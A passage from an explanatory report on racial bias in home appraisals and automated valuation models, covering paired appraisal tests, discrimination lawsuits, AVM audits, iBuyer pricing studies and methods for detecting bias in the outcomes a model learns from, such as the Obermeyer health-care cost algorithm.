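Detecting a gap of $6,833 would take at least 130 pairs, or 260 appraisals. NCRC had six complete pairs. The refinance studies found average gaps of roughly 1% to 4%, so a useful test would probably need at least dozens of pairs, and perhaps hundreds.

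If only a few appraisers discriminate severely, a small test is also likely to miss them. If 4% of appraisers severely undervalue Black owners' homes, as Ambrose and colleagues estimated, a test of seven randomly chosen appraisers would include none of them about three times in four. A test would need 74 appraisers to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Lilien called for more testing, but no larger or randomized paired test of appraisers seems to have appeared by late 2026.

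### Complaints by homeowners

Several homeowners have run informal versions of the test after a low appraisal. The table shows three of their cases and a fourth that the Justice Department brought.

| Owners | Lower valuation | Higher valuation | What differed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abena and Alex Horton, Florida | $330,000 | $465,000 | New appraiser; only the white husband was home | No public finding |
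| Tenisha Tate-Austin and Paul Austin, California | $995,000 | $1.48 million | New appraiser; a white friend posed as the owner | Settlement in 2023 |
| Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, Maryland | $472,000 | $750,000 | New appraiser and lender, seven months later; a white colleague posed as the owner | Lender settled; judge ruled for the appraiser in 2025 |
| Francesca Cheroutes, Colorado | $640,000 | $860,000 | Different appraiser, eight months earlier; no white stand-in | Settlement talks in August 2026 |

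In the first three cases, the second valuation was 41% to 59% higher. But owners usually order a second appraisal because the first looks low. If an appraisal is 15% too low for any reason, an accurate second appraisal will be about 18% higher, even without a white stand-in. A planned paired test avoids this problem because the testers commit to both appraisals in advance.

Increases of 41% or more are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement between appraisers. However, owners who try a white stand-in and get a similar valuation have no reason to contact a reporter or a lawyer. Without knowing how many such owners there are, nobody can use the publicized cases to estimate how often appraisers discriminate.

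The Hortons' experience, which The New York Times reported in August 2020, most resembles the Baltimore design. Abena Horton is Black and Alex Horton is white. Before the second appraisal visit, they removed family photographs and books by Black authors, and Abena left the house. No court or agency appears to have published a finding on why the valuations differed.

Tate-Austin and Austin sued the first appraiser and settled for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether race affected the valuation. Their home is in Marin City, an unincorporated community where Black families settled in the 1940s because they could not live elsewhere in the region. Lilien notes that homes in unincorporated communities tend to be worth less. An appraiser who took comparable sales only from such communities could reach a low figure without reacting to the owners, and that figure would still reflect the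 earlier segregation.

### The ruling in the Connolly and Mott case

Connolly and Mott bought their Baltimore house for $450,000 in 2017 and later improved it. When they tried to refinance through the lender loanDepot in 2021, the appraiser Shane Lanham valued the house at $472,000, and their application failed. They allege that they removed signs of Black identity before a second appraisal, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's summary in *Connolly et al v. Lanham et al* (2023).

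Lanham's figure was 5% above the 2017 price, and the second appraiser's was 67% above it. Neither figure was checked against a sale price, and the true value could have been between them.

The couple sued, and loanDepot settled in early 2024. In July 2025 a federal judge ruled for Lanham without a trial. The judge used a three-step test that applies when plaintiffs have no direct evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs make an initial case, the defendant gives a legitimate reason, and the plaintiffs must then show that the reason was a pretext. Connolly and Mott passed the first step but failed the last, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Insights* (2025).

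Lanham's reasons included the house's location on a busy road, and two appraisal experts supported the valuation. The plaintiffs relied on Junia Howell, the sociologist who co-wrote *Appraised*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge dismisses high profile case involving allegations of racial discrimination* (2025) reports that the judge excluded parts of Howell's testimony because Howell is not an appraiser.

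Peck reports in *Appraiser Vindicated* that the judge accepted Howell's evidence that Lanham valued homes in entirely white neighborhoods above comparable homes in entirely non-white ones. But the judge held that this pattern could not show whether Lanham was discriminating or just reporting market prices.

The ruling means that the plaintiffs did not have enough evidence for a trial, not that the judge found the $472,000 valuation correct. The judge also dismissed Lanham's defamation claim against the couple. Peck, who heads a company that insures appraisers, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had billed $3.15 million, so few homeowners could afford such a case without outside help.

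Another appraiser won a similar case in 2025. For the second appraisal, the plaintiffs had removed family photographs and had a white friend pose as the owner, but it took place a year after the first. According to an opinion article in City Journal, the court noted admitted errors in the second appraisal and found the first well within the range of others from the same period.

### The Justice Department's case against Rocket Mortgage

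Cheroutes, who is Black, applied to Rocket Mortgage to refinance a Denver duplex. Rocket hired Solidifi, an appraisal management company, which assigned the appraisal to Maksym Mykhailyna. The proposed loan of $563,000 was 65% of the duplex's earlier valuation but 88% of Mykhailyna's. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Rocket told Cheroutes to accept the new appraisal or lose the application, and canceled the application when she kept objecting.

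The case has no white stand-in, so the government relies on other appraisals. Cheroutes obtained seven valuations of the duplex between 2013 and 2022, and each except Mykhailyna's was higher than the one before. The last, in March 2022, was $885,000, although the valuer did not inspect the interior.

The government also compares Mykhailyna's methods for different owners. It alleges that for Cheroutes's appraisal, Mykhailyna used only one of six duplex sales within a mile and took the other comparable sales from farther away, in areas with more Black residents. Mykhailyna explained that a boulevard to the west marked the edge of the neighborhood. But Mykhailyna had used sales from across that boulevard a month earlier to value a nearby fourplex with white owners. For comparable sales in worse locations, Mykhailyna allegedly added about 2% in Cheroutes's appraisal and 10% in the white owners'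 appraisal.

This comparison keeps the appraiser the same and changes the owner, which a paired test cannot do. If the allegations are accurate, they are stronger evidence of unequal treatment than two valuations alone. But a fourplex is a different kind of property, so some differences in method could be legitimate.

Part of the $220,000 drop could be because the earlier $860,000 valuation was too high, so the drop is not a measure of bias. Five of the six nearby duplexes sold for between $660,000 and $700,000, and the sixth for $1,221,500. Mykhailyna's valuation was 3% to 9% below the five lower prices, while the earlier valuation was at least 22% above them. These prices do not account for differences in size or condition, so Cheroutes's duplex may well have been worth more than its neighbors.

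In September 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Valuation Review's *Judge allows Rocket Mortgage appraisal bias suit to move forward* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Rocket calls the complaint baseless and says the appraiser was independent.

Colorado revoked Mykhailyna's license in 2025 for a different reason, according to *Rocket and DOJ may be poised to settle appraisal bias suit* (Baynes, 2026). Regulators found that Mykhailyna's company had used unlicensed people abroad to complete appraisals.

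Rocket separately sued the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), arguing that the department's policies held lenders responsible for appraisers' judgments while forbidding lenders to interfere. A judge dismissed that suit as moot in March 2026 because HUD had withdrawn the policies. In August 2026 the parties in the discrimination case told the court there was a "reasonable prospect of settlement". They do not appear to have announced a settlement by early December, and no court has ruled on whether race affected the appraisal.

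### Why paired tests cannot detect a neighborhood discount

A paired test measures the effect of the owner's race within one neighborhood. The earlier model of an appraisal, *P* − *b*(*r*) + *u*, needs one more term for this: *c*, the extra markdown for a Black owner. The two appraisals are then

*A*(white owner) = *P* − *b*(*r*) + *u*₁

*A*(Black owner) = *P* − *b*(*r*) − *c* + *u*₂

and the difference between them is *c* + *u*₁ − *u*₂. Over enough pairs the noise averages out and leaves *c*. A large test could therefore show that appraisers treat Black owners differently, and by how much on average. But the price *P* and the neighborhood markdown *b*(*r*) cancel, along with any discount that discrimination has put into the price.

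If appraisers valued the Oak Street house at its discounted price of $255,000 for Black and white owners alike, a paired test would detect no bias. Lilien similarly writes that racism among buyers would still lower home values in communities of color even if every appraiser were unbiased. Replacing the appraiser with an AVM, which has no contact with the owner, should eliminate *c* but not the discount in the prices it was trained on.

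## How valuation models in use perform across neighborhoods

Researchers and the companies that sell automated valuation models (AVMs) have checked whether the models work equally well in every neighborhood. Nearly all of these audits compare estimates with sale prices, so they can measure how far the estimates miss those prices and in which direction, but they can't detect a discount already in the prices.

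### Why the same miss matters more on a cheap home

Suppose an AVM values two homes $15,000 below their sale prices, and each buyer wants to borrow 80% of the price.

| | $100,000 home | $300,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| Miss as a share of the price | 15% | 5% |
| Loan | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| AVM estimate | $85,000 | $285,000 |
| Loan as a share of the estimate | 94% | 84% |

A lender relying on the estimates would consider the first loan much riskier. Percentage error is therefore a sensible measure for borrowers, but it can be larger in a cheap neighborhood even if the model's dollar errors are no larger there.

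Some features that an automated valuation model has no data on affect the price of cheap and expensive homes by about the same dollar amount. A worn-out furnace might take $8,000 off the price of any home, which is 8% of a $100,000 home but less than 3% of a $300,000 one. Other missing features, such as a good view, probably add more dollars to the price of an expensive home. Percentage errors should therefore tend to be larger on cheaper homes, though not always three times as large on a home worth a third as much.

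Discrimination can also raise the percentage error by lowering the price. If it cuts a home's price from $300,000 to $255,000 and the model is still off by $15,000, the percentage error rises from 5% to 5.9%. But flood risk that lowered the price by the same amount would have the same effect, so a larger percentage error is not evidence of discrimination.

The size of errors also does not indicate their direction. If an AVM values half the homes in a neighborhood 15% too high and the other half 15% too low, its errors are large but average zero. Such errors can still harm individual owners and buyers, but the model does not undervalue the neighborhood as a whole.

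### The Urban Institute's audits

The Urban Institute, a think tank, published its first audit of automated valuations in December 2020. The audit compared the valuations with sale prices in three cities and found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones, according to the trade publication MReport. Lower sale prices significantly increased the percentage error in all three cities.

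Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) gave the same explanation in *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, using data from Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC. DSNews reports that the average error in dollars was larger in majority-white neighborhoods, and that the error was larger in majority-Black neighborhoods only as a share of the sale price.

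These results measure only the size of errors, so they don't show that AVMs undervalue homes in majority-Black neighborhoods. Urban Institute researchers warned that a low estimate could cause a sale to fall through. If a model overvalues a home, the buyer may pay or borrow too much.

The first audit also noted that AVMs historically could not account for a home's condition. If homes in majority-Black neighborhoods vary more in condition, that could explain the larger errors. A later Urban Institute report tested this in Atlanta and Memphis, using machine-learning models and property data from the company Cape Analytics. Machine learning made the models more accurate. But after the researchers controlled for condition, errors were still as much as 5 percentage points larger in majority-Black neighborhoods, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of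 appraisal bias*.

### Redlined areas of Atlanta

Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, studied whether AVMs are less accurate in areas that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded poorly in the 1930s. They combined its maps of Atlanta with home sales from 2018 and measured errors as a percentage of the sale price.

| Neighborhoods | Size of AVM error |
|---|---|
| Majority-white | 12.5% |
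| All majority-Black | 31.1% |
| Majority-Black and historically redlined | 43.1% |

These errors are far larger than the 7% that Zillow reports nationally for homes off the market. Zillow's figure is a median, and a few very cheap sales can raise the average error far above the median. Suppose an AVM misses by 10% on nine homes and values a tenth at $70,000, but the tenth sells for $20,000 in a distressed sale. The error on that home is 250%, so the average error is 34%, while the median is still 10%. If the Atlanta figures are averages, they may partly reflect sales like this.

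After controlling for other factors, Neal and colleagues estimated that errors were 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas, or an extra $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296. The estimate compares homes with the same sale price, so low prices alone can't explain the difference.

It is harder to say whether redlining caused the difference. Majority-Black neighborhoods accounted for 77% of sales in the lowest-graded areas, so the effects of old grades and current racial makeup are hard to separate. The same analysis found that prices were 64% lower in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones, all else equal. Brookings' national estimate was 23% with its full set of controls, so the Atlanta analysis may have left out important differences between homes or neighborhoods.

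### Studies by companies that sell AVMs

Veros, which sells an automated valuation model (AVM) to lenders, reported no evidence of racial bias in its own product. Its economists, Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox, used sales from December 2021 in 50 Chicago ZIP codes and compared each price with the model's estimate immediately before the sale. Veros submitted the study to the federal agencies writing quality standards for AVMs and recommended the study's method as "a solid baseline" for testing discrimination (Veros, 2023). The company therefore had a commercial interest in both the result and the method.

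| Error relative to the sale price | Typical ZIP code | Change as the Black share of residents rises |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% too low | 2.5% of homes | Not significant |
| At least 15% too high | 6.7% of homes | From 5.7% with no Black residents to 7.1% at half Black |
| Median error, ignoring direction | 2.4% | Not significant |

The result on undervaluation is fairly strong. The reported figures imply that serious undervaluation is at most about one percentage point more common in an entirely Black ZIP code than in one with no Black residents. But overvaluation increased with the Black share of residents, and the increase was statistically significant. Veros had decided to treat overvaluation as a sign of bias only if it was more common in white neighborhoods, so this did not change its conclusion. We can't tell from sale prices whether the high estimates were wrong or closer to the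 discrimination-free price, as with the equal-value model on Oak Street.

The very small median error suggests the test was easy. The error is close to Zillow's for homes on the market, when Zillow's model can use the asking price, and far below Zillow's for other homes. Veros uses data from multiple listing services, and most of the Chicago homes would have been listed just before they sold. Its model may therefore have had access to many of the asking prices.

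The Veros model also gives no value when its component models disagree strongly. This is a reasonable precaution for a lender, but it excludes hard-to-value homes from an accuracy test. If such homes are more common in Black neighborhoods, an audit of the remaining estimates would miss part of the disparity. The study doesn't report how often the model gave no value in each ZIP code.

Agrawal told National Mortgage News that Veros and the Urban Institute probably got different results because they used different models. The asking prices and missing estimates may also have contributed, and Chicago may differ from Atlanta and Memphis.

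HouseCanary, another AVM company, also found "no evidence" of racial bias in its own model. According to National Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary* (2021), the company's estimates became more favorable to homeowners as the minority share of residents rose. Like the overvaluation in the Veros study, this could happen because a model's estimates fall closer to the average than actual prices do, and so are too high where prices are low.

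HouseCanary contrasted its results with Freddie Mac's finding that appraisals below the contract price are more common in Black and Latino neighborhoods. The comparison is unfair because appraisers see the contract price and usually match or exceed it, whereas an AVM that didn't know the price, and had no tendency to be high or low, would come in below it about half the time. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same homes without revealing the price.

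### A test that does not rely on sale prices

In all the audits so far, "no evidence of bias" can mean only that a model matches sale prices about equally well in different neighborhoods. In a second Veros study, from 2023, Agrawal and Fox used a different benchmark. They compared AVM estimates on the two sides of four boundaries from the 1930s maps of Los Angeles County. Each boundary separated an area with the second-best grade from one with the worst.

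Homes on the redlined side had lower median values and tended to be smaller, with smaller lots and more variation in quality and condition. After adjusting for physical differences, Agrawal and Fox found that the AVM gave comparable estimates on both sides. The test assumes that physically similar homes near a boundary should have the same value, but it does not require correct sale prices.

However, the study attributes the physical differences to redlining, so adjusting for them removes part of the effect of past discrimination. A discount across a whole district would also lower the estimates on both sides of a boundary, leaving no gap between them. The study is better evidence that the model adds no separate penalty to the redlined side than that its values are free of discrimination.

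### How market changes affect an audit

Tax assessors also use AVMs, and Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, provides an unusually good test of one. Until 2018 the county valued homes with simple regressions and undocumented manual changes. It later introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared areas that had the new model with areas that did not yet have it, using 176,567 sales for the main analysis of Chicago. Liu treated sale prices as the homes' true values, which is reasonable for a tax meant to be proportional to market value.

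Chicago had been taxing cheap homes too heavily. Liu's estimates imply that in 2020, the ratio of assessed value to price was about 35% lower for a $543,000 home than for a $200,000 one. The new model reduced this difference to about 19%. The average error fell from 40% to 28%. The link between overassessment and a neighborhood's minority share also weakened, although that estimate is less precise.

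Liu attributes the improvement to more flexible formulas and more detailed location data. The old regressions used the same weights throughout a township, which pulled estimates toward the middle and overvalued cheap homes. But in 2021 the county also adjusted whole groups of estimates toward recent sale prices, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

Some of the apparent overassessment of cheaper homes may also be a statistical artifact. Suppose two identical homes both have an estimate of $200,000, and by chance one sells for $180,000 and the other for $220,000. The estimate is 11% too high for the first and 9% too low for the second. An analyst who sorts homes by sale price will therefore find that cheaper homes are overvalued, even if the model treats them all alike.

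The result of an audit can depend on its timing, as it did in the southern suburbs. In 2017 their assessments were as unfair to cheap homes as Chicago's, yet the new model brought no detectable improvement in 2023. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because the county updates assessments only every three years, these increases corrected part of the overassessment before the county adopted the new model.

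Price growth then stalled in 2023 in the neighborhoods where it had been fastest, and the new estimates there were too high. In Chicago, prices kept rising in the fast-growing neighborhoods, and the same model's estimates were too low. An auditor could therefore find errors in opposite directions without any change in the algorithm. Veros updates its data daily, which should reduce this problem, but its Chicago audit covered only one month in a market with steep price gains.

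### Investors who use algorithms to choose homes

Some companies also use valuation models to decide which homes to buy and how much to offer, which can change the prices the models estimate.

Software needs digital records, and counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee moved their property records from paper to online databases in different years. Because of this, Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, could compare counties before and after the change, and with counties that had not yet made it, using 6.7 million sales from 2009 to 2021.

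Raymond identified algorithmic investors by looking for companies that said they used predictive models or employed data scientists to help choose homes. The 35 companies bought almost no homes in a typical county before it digitized its records, but about 2% of all homes sold within three years afterward. Counties digitized records in batches, and the companies bought homes with digital records but very few similar homes nearby whose records were still on paper. Local economic growth is therefore unlikely to explain the companies' arrival.

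Before digitization, Black and Hispanic sellers received 5.8% less than white sellers for similar homes in the same block group, an area of about 700 homes. Afterward the gap was 3.2%, or 45% smaller. Average prices rose by about 5% for minority sellers and 2% for white sellers. In counties that algorithmic investors never entered, the gap did not change significantly.

The investors paid about the same for similar homes whatever the seller's race, but they bought too few homes to explain most of the reduction. About 80% of it came from people buying homes to live in, who began paying minority sellers more. Raymond considered two explanations:

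- **Competition.** Ordinary buyers had to bid more because algorithmic investors wanted the same homes. This should mainly affect homes with digital records.
- **Comparable sales.** The investors' purchases raised the prices that agents and appraisers used to value other homes nearby. This should also help sellers whose records were still on paper.

The gap narrowed mainly for homes with digital records, so competition is the better explanation.

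### Were the earlier prices too low?

Minority sellers' homes might have been worse in ways that buyers could see but the records missed. In that case, the algorithms' prices would have been too high and the earlier prices right. Raymond tested this by adding photographs to the analysis for 35,000 sales. Controlling for a home's exterior appearance reduced the gap only from 5.9% to 5.1%, and interior photographs made little further difference.

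Raymond also found that investors did not earn less on homes they had bought from minority sellers, using either later resale prices or the next tax assessment to measure returns. Resales are the stronger evidence because an assessor may follow the price the investor paid. The investors also didn't report spending more on improvements to these homes.

The size of the original gap is less certain. It was 5.8% overall but only 2.9% in a smaller sample of homes on the same census block (about 30 homes), so small differences in location may explain part of it. The evidence still suggests that some minority sellers had been accepting less than their homes were worth to other buyers.

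### Why a model can ignore the seller's race but not the neighborhood's

Algorithms trained on past prices can treat sellers equally even if those prices contain discrimination. Isaac Slaughter, who led a study of other algorithmic buyers, said in the Communications of the ACM article *iBuyers, AI, and Real Estate* that one might expect such models to learn the discrimination too. Whether they do depends on what information their data contain.

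Let *q* be 1 if the seller is Black or Hispanic and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be the amount by which this lowers the price. Leaving out the buyer's race, the earlier model of a recorded price becomes

*P* = *P*\* − *d*(*r*) − *sq* + *ε*.

A typical AVM takes a home's location as an input, but not the seller's race. It therefore learns the full neighborhood discount *d*(*r*), but only the average of *sq* among similar homes.

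Suppose discrimination has lowered the price of the Oak Street house from $300,000 to $255,000 for a white seller and to $240,000 for a Black seller. If two-thirds of sellers on the street are Black, the average price is $245,000, and an AVM would set that price for every seller. A Black seller would get $5,000 more than without the AVM, and a white seller would get $10,000 less. Both would get $55,000 less than the price without discrimination.

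Raymond's framework is more optimistic because it assumes that an algorithm's predictions contain no human error, which is true only if the outcomes the algorithm learns from contain none either. Some investors also predict rents and repair costs, which may help them find homes that ordinary buyers undervalue.

### iBuyers in Charlotte

iBuyers are companies, such as Opendoor and Offerpad, that use AVMs to make quick offers for homes, which they then resell. Slaughter, Brown and Weber (2024), in *The Impact of iBuying is About More Than Just Racial Disparities*, examined what they paid in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. The data covered 50,344 property transfers from 2018 to 2023, including every iBuyer transaction and a random 30% of the others. For sellers' race they used voter registration records, in which people report it themselves, though only 47% of the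 buyers and sellers could be matched.

Their statistical model controlled for more than 50 features of the home and neighborhood, including the neighborhood's racial makeup. The table gives estimated prices for comparable homes, relative to what a Black seller would get from an iBuyer.

| Seller | Sale to an individual | Sale to an iBuyer | Effect of choosing an iBuyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +$31,675 | +$4,436 | −$27,239 |
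| Black | −$4,376 | $0 | +$4,376 |

Individual buyers paid white sellers $36,051 more than Black sellers, while iBuyers paid white sellers $4,436 more. Lower payments to white sellers account for 86% of the reduction in the gap. Black sellers may well have gained nothing, since the margin of error runs from a loss of about $4,700 to a gain of about $13,400. A fairness test that only compared what iBuyers paid each group would not show that the gap shrank mostly because white sellers received less.

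A simple explanation is that iBuyers pay everyone less in return for a quick sale, but otherwise offer the same price regardless of race. Black owners made 23% of the sales to iBuyers. If a model averaged prices over that mix of sellers, and the company then deducted $20,000 for convenience, white sellers would lose about $28,300 by choosing an iBuyer and Black sellers would gain about $7,800. Both figures are within the study's margins of error. This doesn't prove the explanation, because a different mix of sellers would also fit with a different deduction.

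Unrecorded differences between homes may also exaggerate the gap. Before controls, the median price of homes sold by white owners was $385,000 when the buyer was an individual and $302,500 when it was an iBuyer. For Black sellers, the two medians were almost the same. If the controls didn't fully capture what made the more expensive homes valuable, iBuyers would appear to underpay white sellers by more than they did.

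Slaughter and colleagues checked this by replacing the individual home features with the county's assessed values. The gap in what individual buyers paid fell to $14,212, and the gap for iBuyers became $2,220 in favor of Black sellers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Assessed values may be biased, so the true gap among individual buyers remains uncertain, but in both versions the estimate was much larger than the one for iBuyers.

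This agrees with Raymond's finding that algorithmic investors pay about the same regardless of the seller's race. The two studies differ on whether sellers benefit, partly because they measure different things. Raymond estimated how the arrival of algorithmic investors changed prices across a market, including what other buyers paid. The Charlotte study compared two kinds of buyer in the same market, so it can't show whether competition from iBuyers raised other buyers' offers. It also controlled for neighborhood, so it can't show whether iBuyers offer less in Black neighborhoods than they would without discrimination.

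### How purchases by algorithm become training data

Each of these purchases enters the public record as a sale, and later AVMs can learn from it. Algorithmic investors made only about 2% of purchases in Raymond's counties, but their competition also changed what other buyers paid. A model trained on the new prices would learn a smaller price gap between minority and white sellers.

An iBuyer usually creates two sale records for the same home, a purchase and a resale a few months later. If it buys a home for $300,000 and resells it for $318,000, part of the difference may be a discount the seller accepted for a quick sale, but an AVM that tracks prices through repeat sales could count that discount as a rise in market prices. Developers can look for these sales because deeds name the buyer, as Slaughter and colleagues did using a list of more than 300 company names.

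AVMs can also influence prices without buying anything, if buyers and sellers rely on their estimates. Let *H* be what buyers would pay using only their own judgment, and let *w* be the weight they give to an AVM that predicts the last price, *P*ₜ. The next price is then

*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wP*ₜ

and its distance from *H* is

*H* − *P*ₜ₊₁ = *w*(*H* − *P*ₜ).

Suppose prejudice disappeared and buyers judged the Oak Street house to be worth $300,000, but its last recorded price was $255,000. If *w* is 0.3, the remaining discount falls from $45,000 to $13,500 after one round of sales and to about $4,000 after two. If *w* is 0.9, the discount is still more than $36,000 after two rounds. The AVM slows the recovery in both cases, but it can make the discount permanent only if buyers ignore their own judgment entirely.

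How much weight people give these estimates is uncertain. Liu cites a study showing that sellers changed how they used Zillow's estimates after the company's home-buying business failed in 2021, so people seem to pay attention to them. Lenders can add to the estimates' effect when a low one leads a buyer and seller to renegotiate, as happens after low appraisals.

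## Ways to detect discrimination in the outcomes a model learns from

Sale prices alone can't show how much of a price gap comes from discrimination, so an analyst needs information from outside the labels to detect label bias. This can be a second measure of the same thing, a check on the people who produced the labels, or a record of what happened later. Historical events such as the 1930s lending maps and the 1948 ruling on covenants can also help. An analyst who has none of these can still calculate how much label bias would overturn a result.

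Most tests of these methods come from outside housing.

### A health care model that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the next year. Hospitals took a high predicted cost as a sign of poor health. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

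The researchers had costs, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients of each race who had the same score *R*. If the score means the same thing for both groups, then for an outcome *Y*

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

This was nearly true when *Y* was cost but false when *Y* was health. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores.

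The two results differ because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care when both had the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to understate Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, distrust and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons for the lower spending. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the health gap disappeared. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

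They also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

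All three models selected patients with high costs and many illnesses, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

### When a second measure is good enough

Suppose a label understates the truth for some group by *d*₁ on average, and a second measure in the same units understates it by *d*₂. On average, then,

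second measure − label = *d*₁ − *d*₂.

The truth cancels out. If both measures contain the same bias, the difference is zero and the comparison reveals nothing.

An imperfect second measure can still support a finding if its errors make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. The count of chronic illnesses therefore probably missed more illness among Black patients, and the true gap was probably larger than the measured one.

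Another objection is that some of the gap could arise even with correct labels. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.90 chronic illnesses, compared with 1.20 for white patients. An imperfect score that ignores race will usually miss part of this difference, so Black patients will be sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined health with cost, and kept the same inputs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, so most of the excess came from the original label.

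### What followed the health care study

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes what Obermeyer and several co-authors learned from later advising other organizations. In their experience, models that predict the wrong target are far more common than models that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups. Accuracy checks can reveal only the second problem. They recommend writing down the ideal target before looking at any data, then judging the model against it.

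The Biden administration wrote a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", according to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, but lawsuits and administrative changes have left the rule's future uncertain.

A newer method called AEquity can compare possible labels with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested it on the three labels from the original study and found that a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one. But AEquity can only choose among the labels an analyst supplies. If the candidates for home valuation were sale prices, asking prices and appraisals, all three could contain the same neighborhood discount.

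### Checking the people who produce the labels

Some labels are human judgments, such as a moderator's decision that a post is bullying. Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook proposed checking such labels with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, child welfare and policing.

The method assumes that each post gives the moderator an impression of some strength, and that the moderator removes the post if the impression exceeds a threshold *t*. Impressions of harmless posts follow a bell curve centered at 0, and impressions of posts that break the rules follow one centered at *k*, with the same spread. Experts review a subset of posts to establish the truth. Their verdicts give the moderators' false positive rate (the share of harmless posts they remove) and false negative rate (the share of rule-breaking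 posts they miss). From these,

*t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

*k* = *t* − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If a share *v* of a group's posts break the rules, a post exactly at the threshold breaks them with probability

*q* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *v*)/*v*) × exp(−*tk* + *k*²/2)).

Moderators who consider mistakes equally costly for every group should have the same *q* for every group.

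Suppose moderators remove 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of rule-breaking ones in each of two groups of users. A standard fairness test finds no problem because the error rates are equal. But if 10% of the first group's posts and 20% of the second group's break the rules, *q* is 23% for the first group and 40% for the second, which means the moderators demand much stronger evidence before removing the second group's posts.

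Bakalar and colleagues explain the method with an example like this and report no results from Facebook's own data. They also point out its limits. The two bell curves fit poorly if many posts are truly ambiguous. A low *k* could mean that the posts are hard to judge, or that moderators are careless with one group's posts. A bias that the experts share with the moderators would not show up in the comparison.

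In home valuation, the nearest equivalent is an appraiser's decision about whether a house supports its contract price. If reviewers revalued a random sample of houses, an analyst could estimate how much evidence of overpricing appraisers require before they give a low appraisal in Black neighborhoods and in white ones. That would help measure the appraisers' own markdown, but it would not reveal a discount in the sale prices, because the reviewers would rely on the same comparable sales. A sale price is also just what a buyer agreed to pay, so an expert can't mark it right or wrong.

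### Using later outcomes

Later results can reveal that a decision-maker held one group to a stricter standard. Suppose an appraiser undervalues a house and the owner later defaults on the mortgage. The lender should then recover more from selling the house, relative to its appraisal, than it does on other houses.

If foreclosure lowers any house's price by 20%, the Elm Street house, appraised at its market price of $300,000, sells for $240,000, or 80% of the appraisal. The Oak Street house has a market price of $255,000, but an appraiser values it at $245,000. It sells for $204,000, or 83% of the appraisal. Comparing the two percentages can detect the appraiser's $10,000 markdown but not the $45,000 gap in market price between the two houses, because the buyer of the foreclosed house also pays less on Oak Street.

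Real foreclosures don't lower every price by the same percentage. In *Racial Disparities in Housing Returns*, Kermani and Wong (2026) found that foreclosures and short sales (sales for less than the owner owes) are more common among Black and Hispanic owners and severely reduce their returns. The working-paper version adds that these owners tend to live where such sales destroy more of a home's value. The Minneapolis Fed's *Economic uncertainty hits home ownership*, which presents their research, reports that among people who bought in the same year and county, the annual return on these sales was −11.4% for Black owners and −8.9% for white owners.

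Losses like these could hide low appraisals. If foreclosure lowers the Oak Street price by 25% instead of 20%, the house sells for $191,250, which is 78% of the appraisal. An analyst would then conclude that the appraisal was too high. The records also leave out buyers who never got a loan because the appraisal was too low.

Ordinary resales avoid the effects of foreclosure. The gain between two sales is

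log *P*₂ − log *P*₁ = growth in log *P*\* + log(1 − *δ*₂) − log(1 − *δ*₁)

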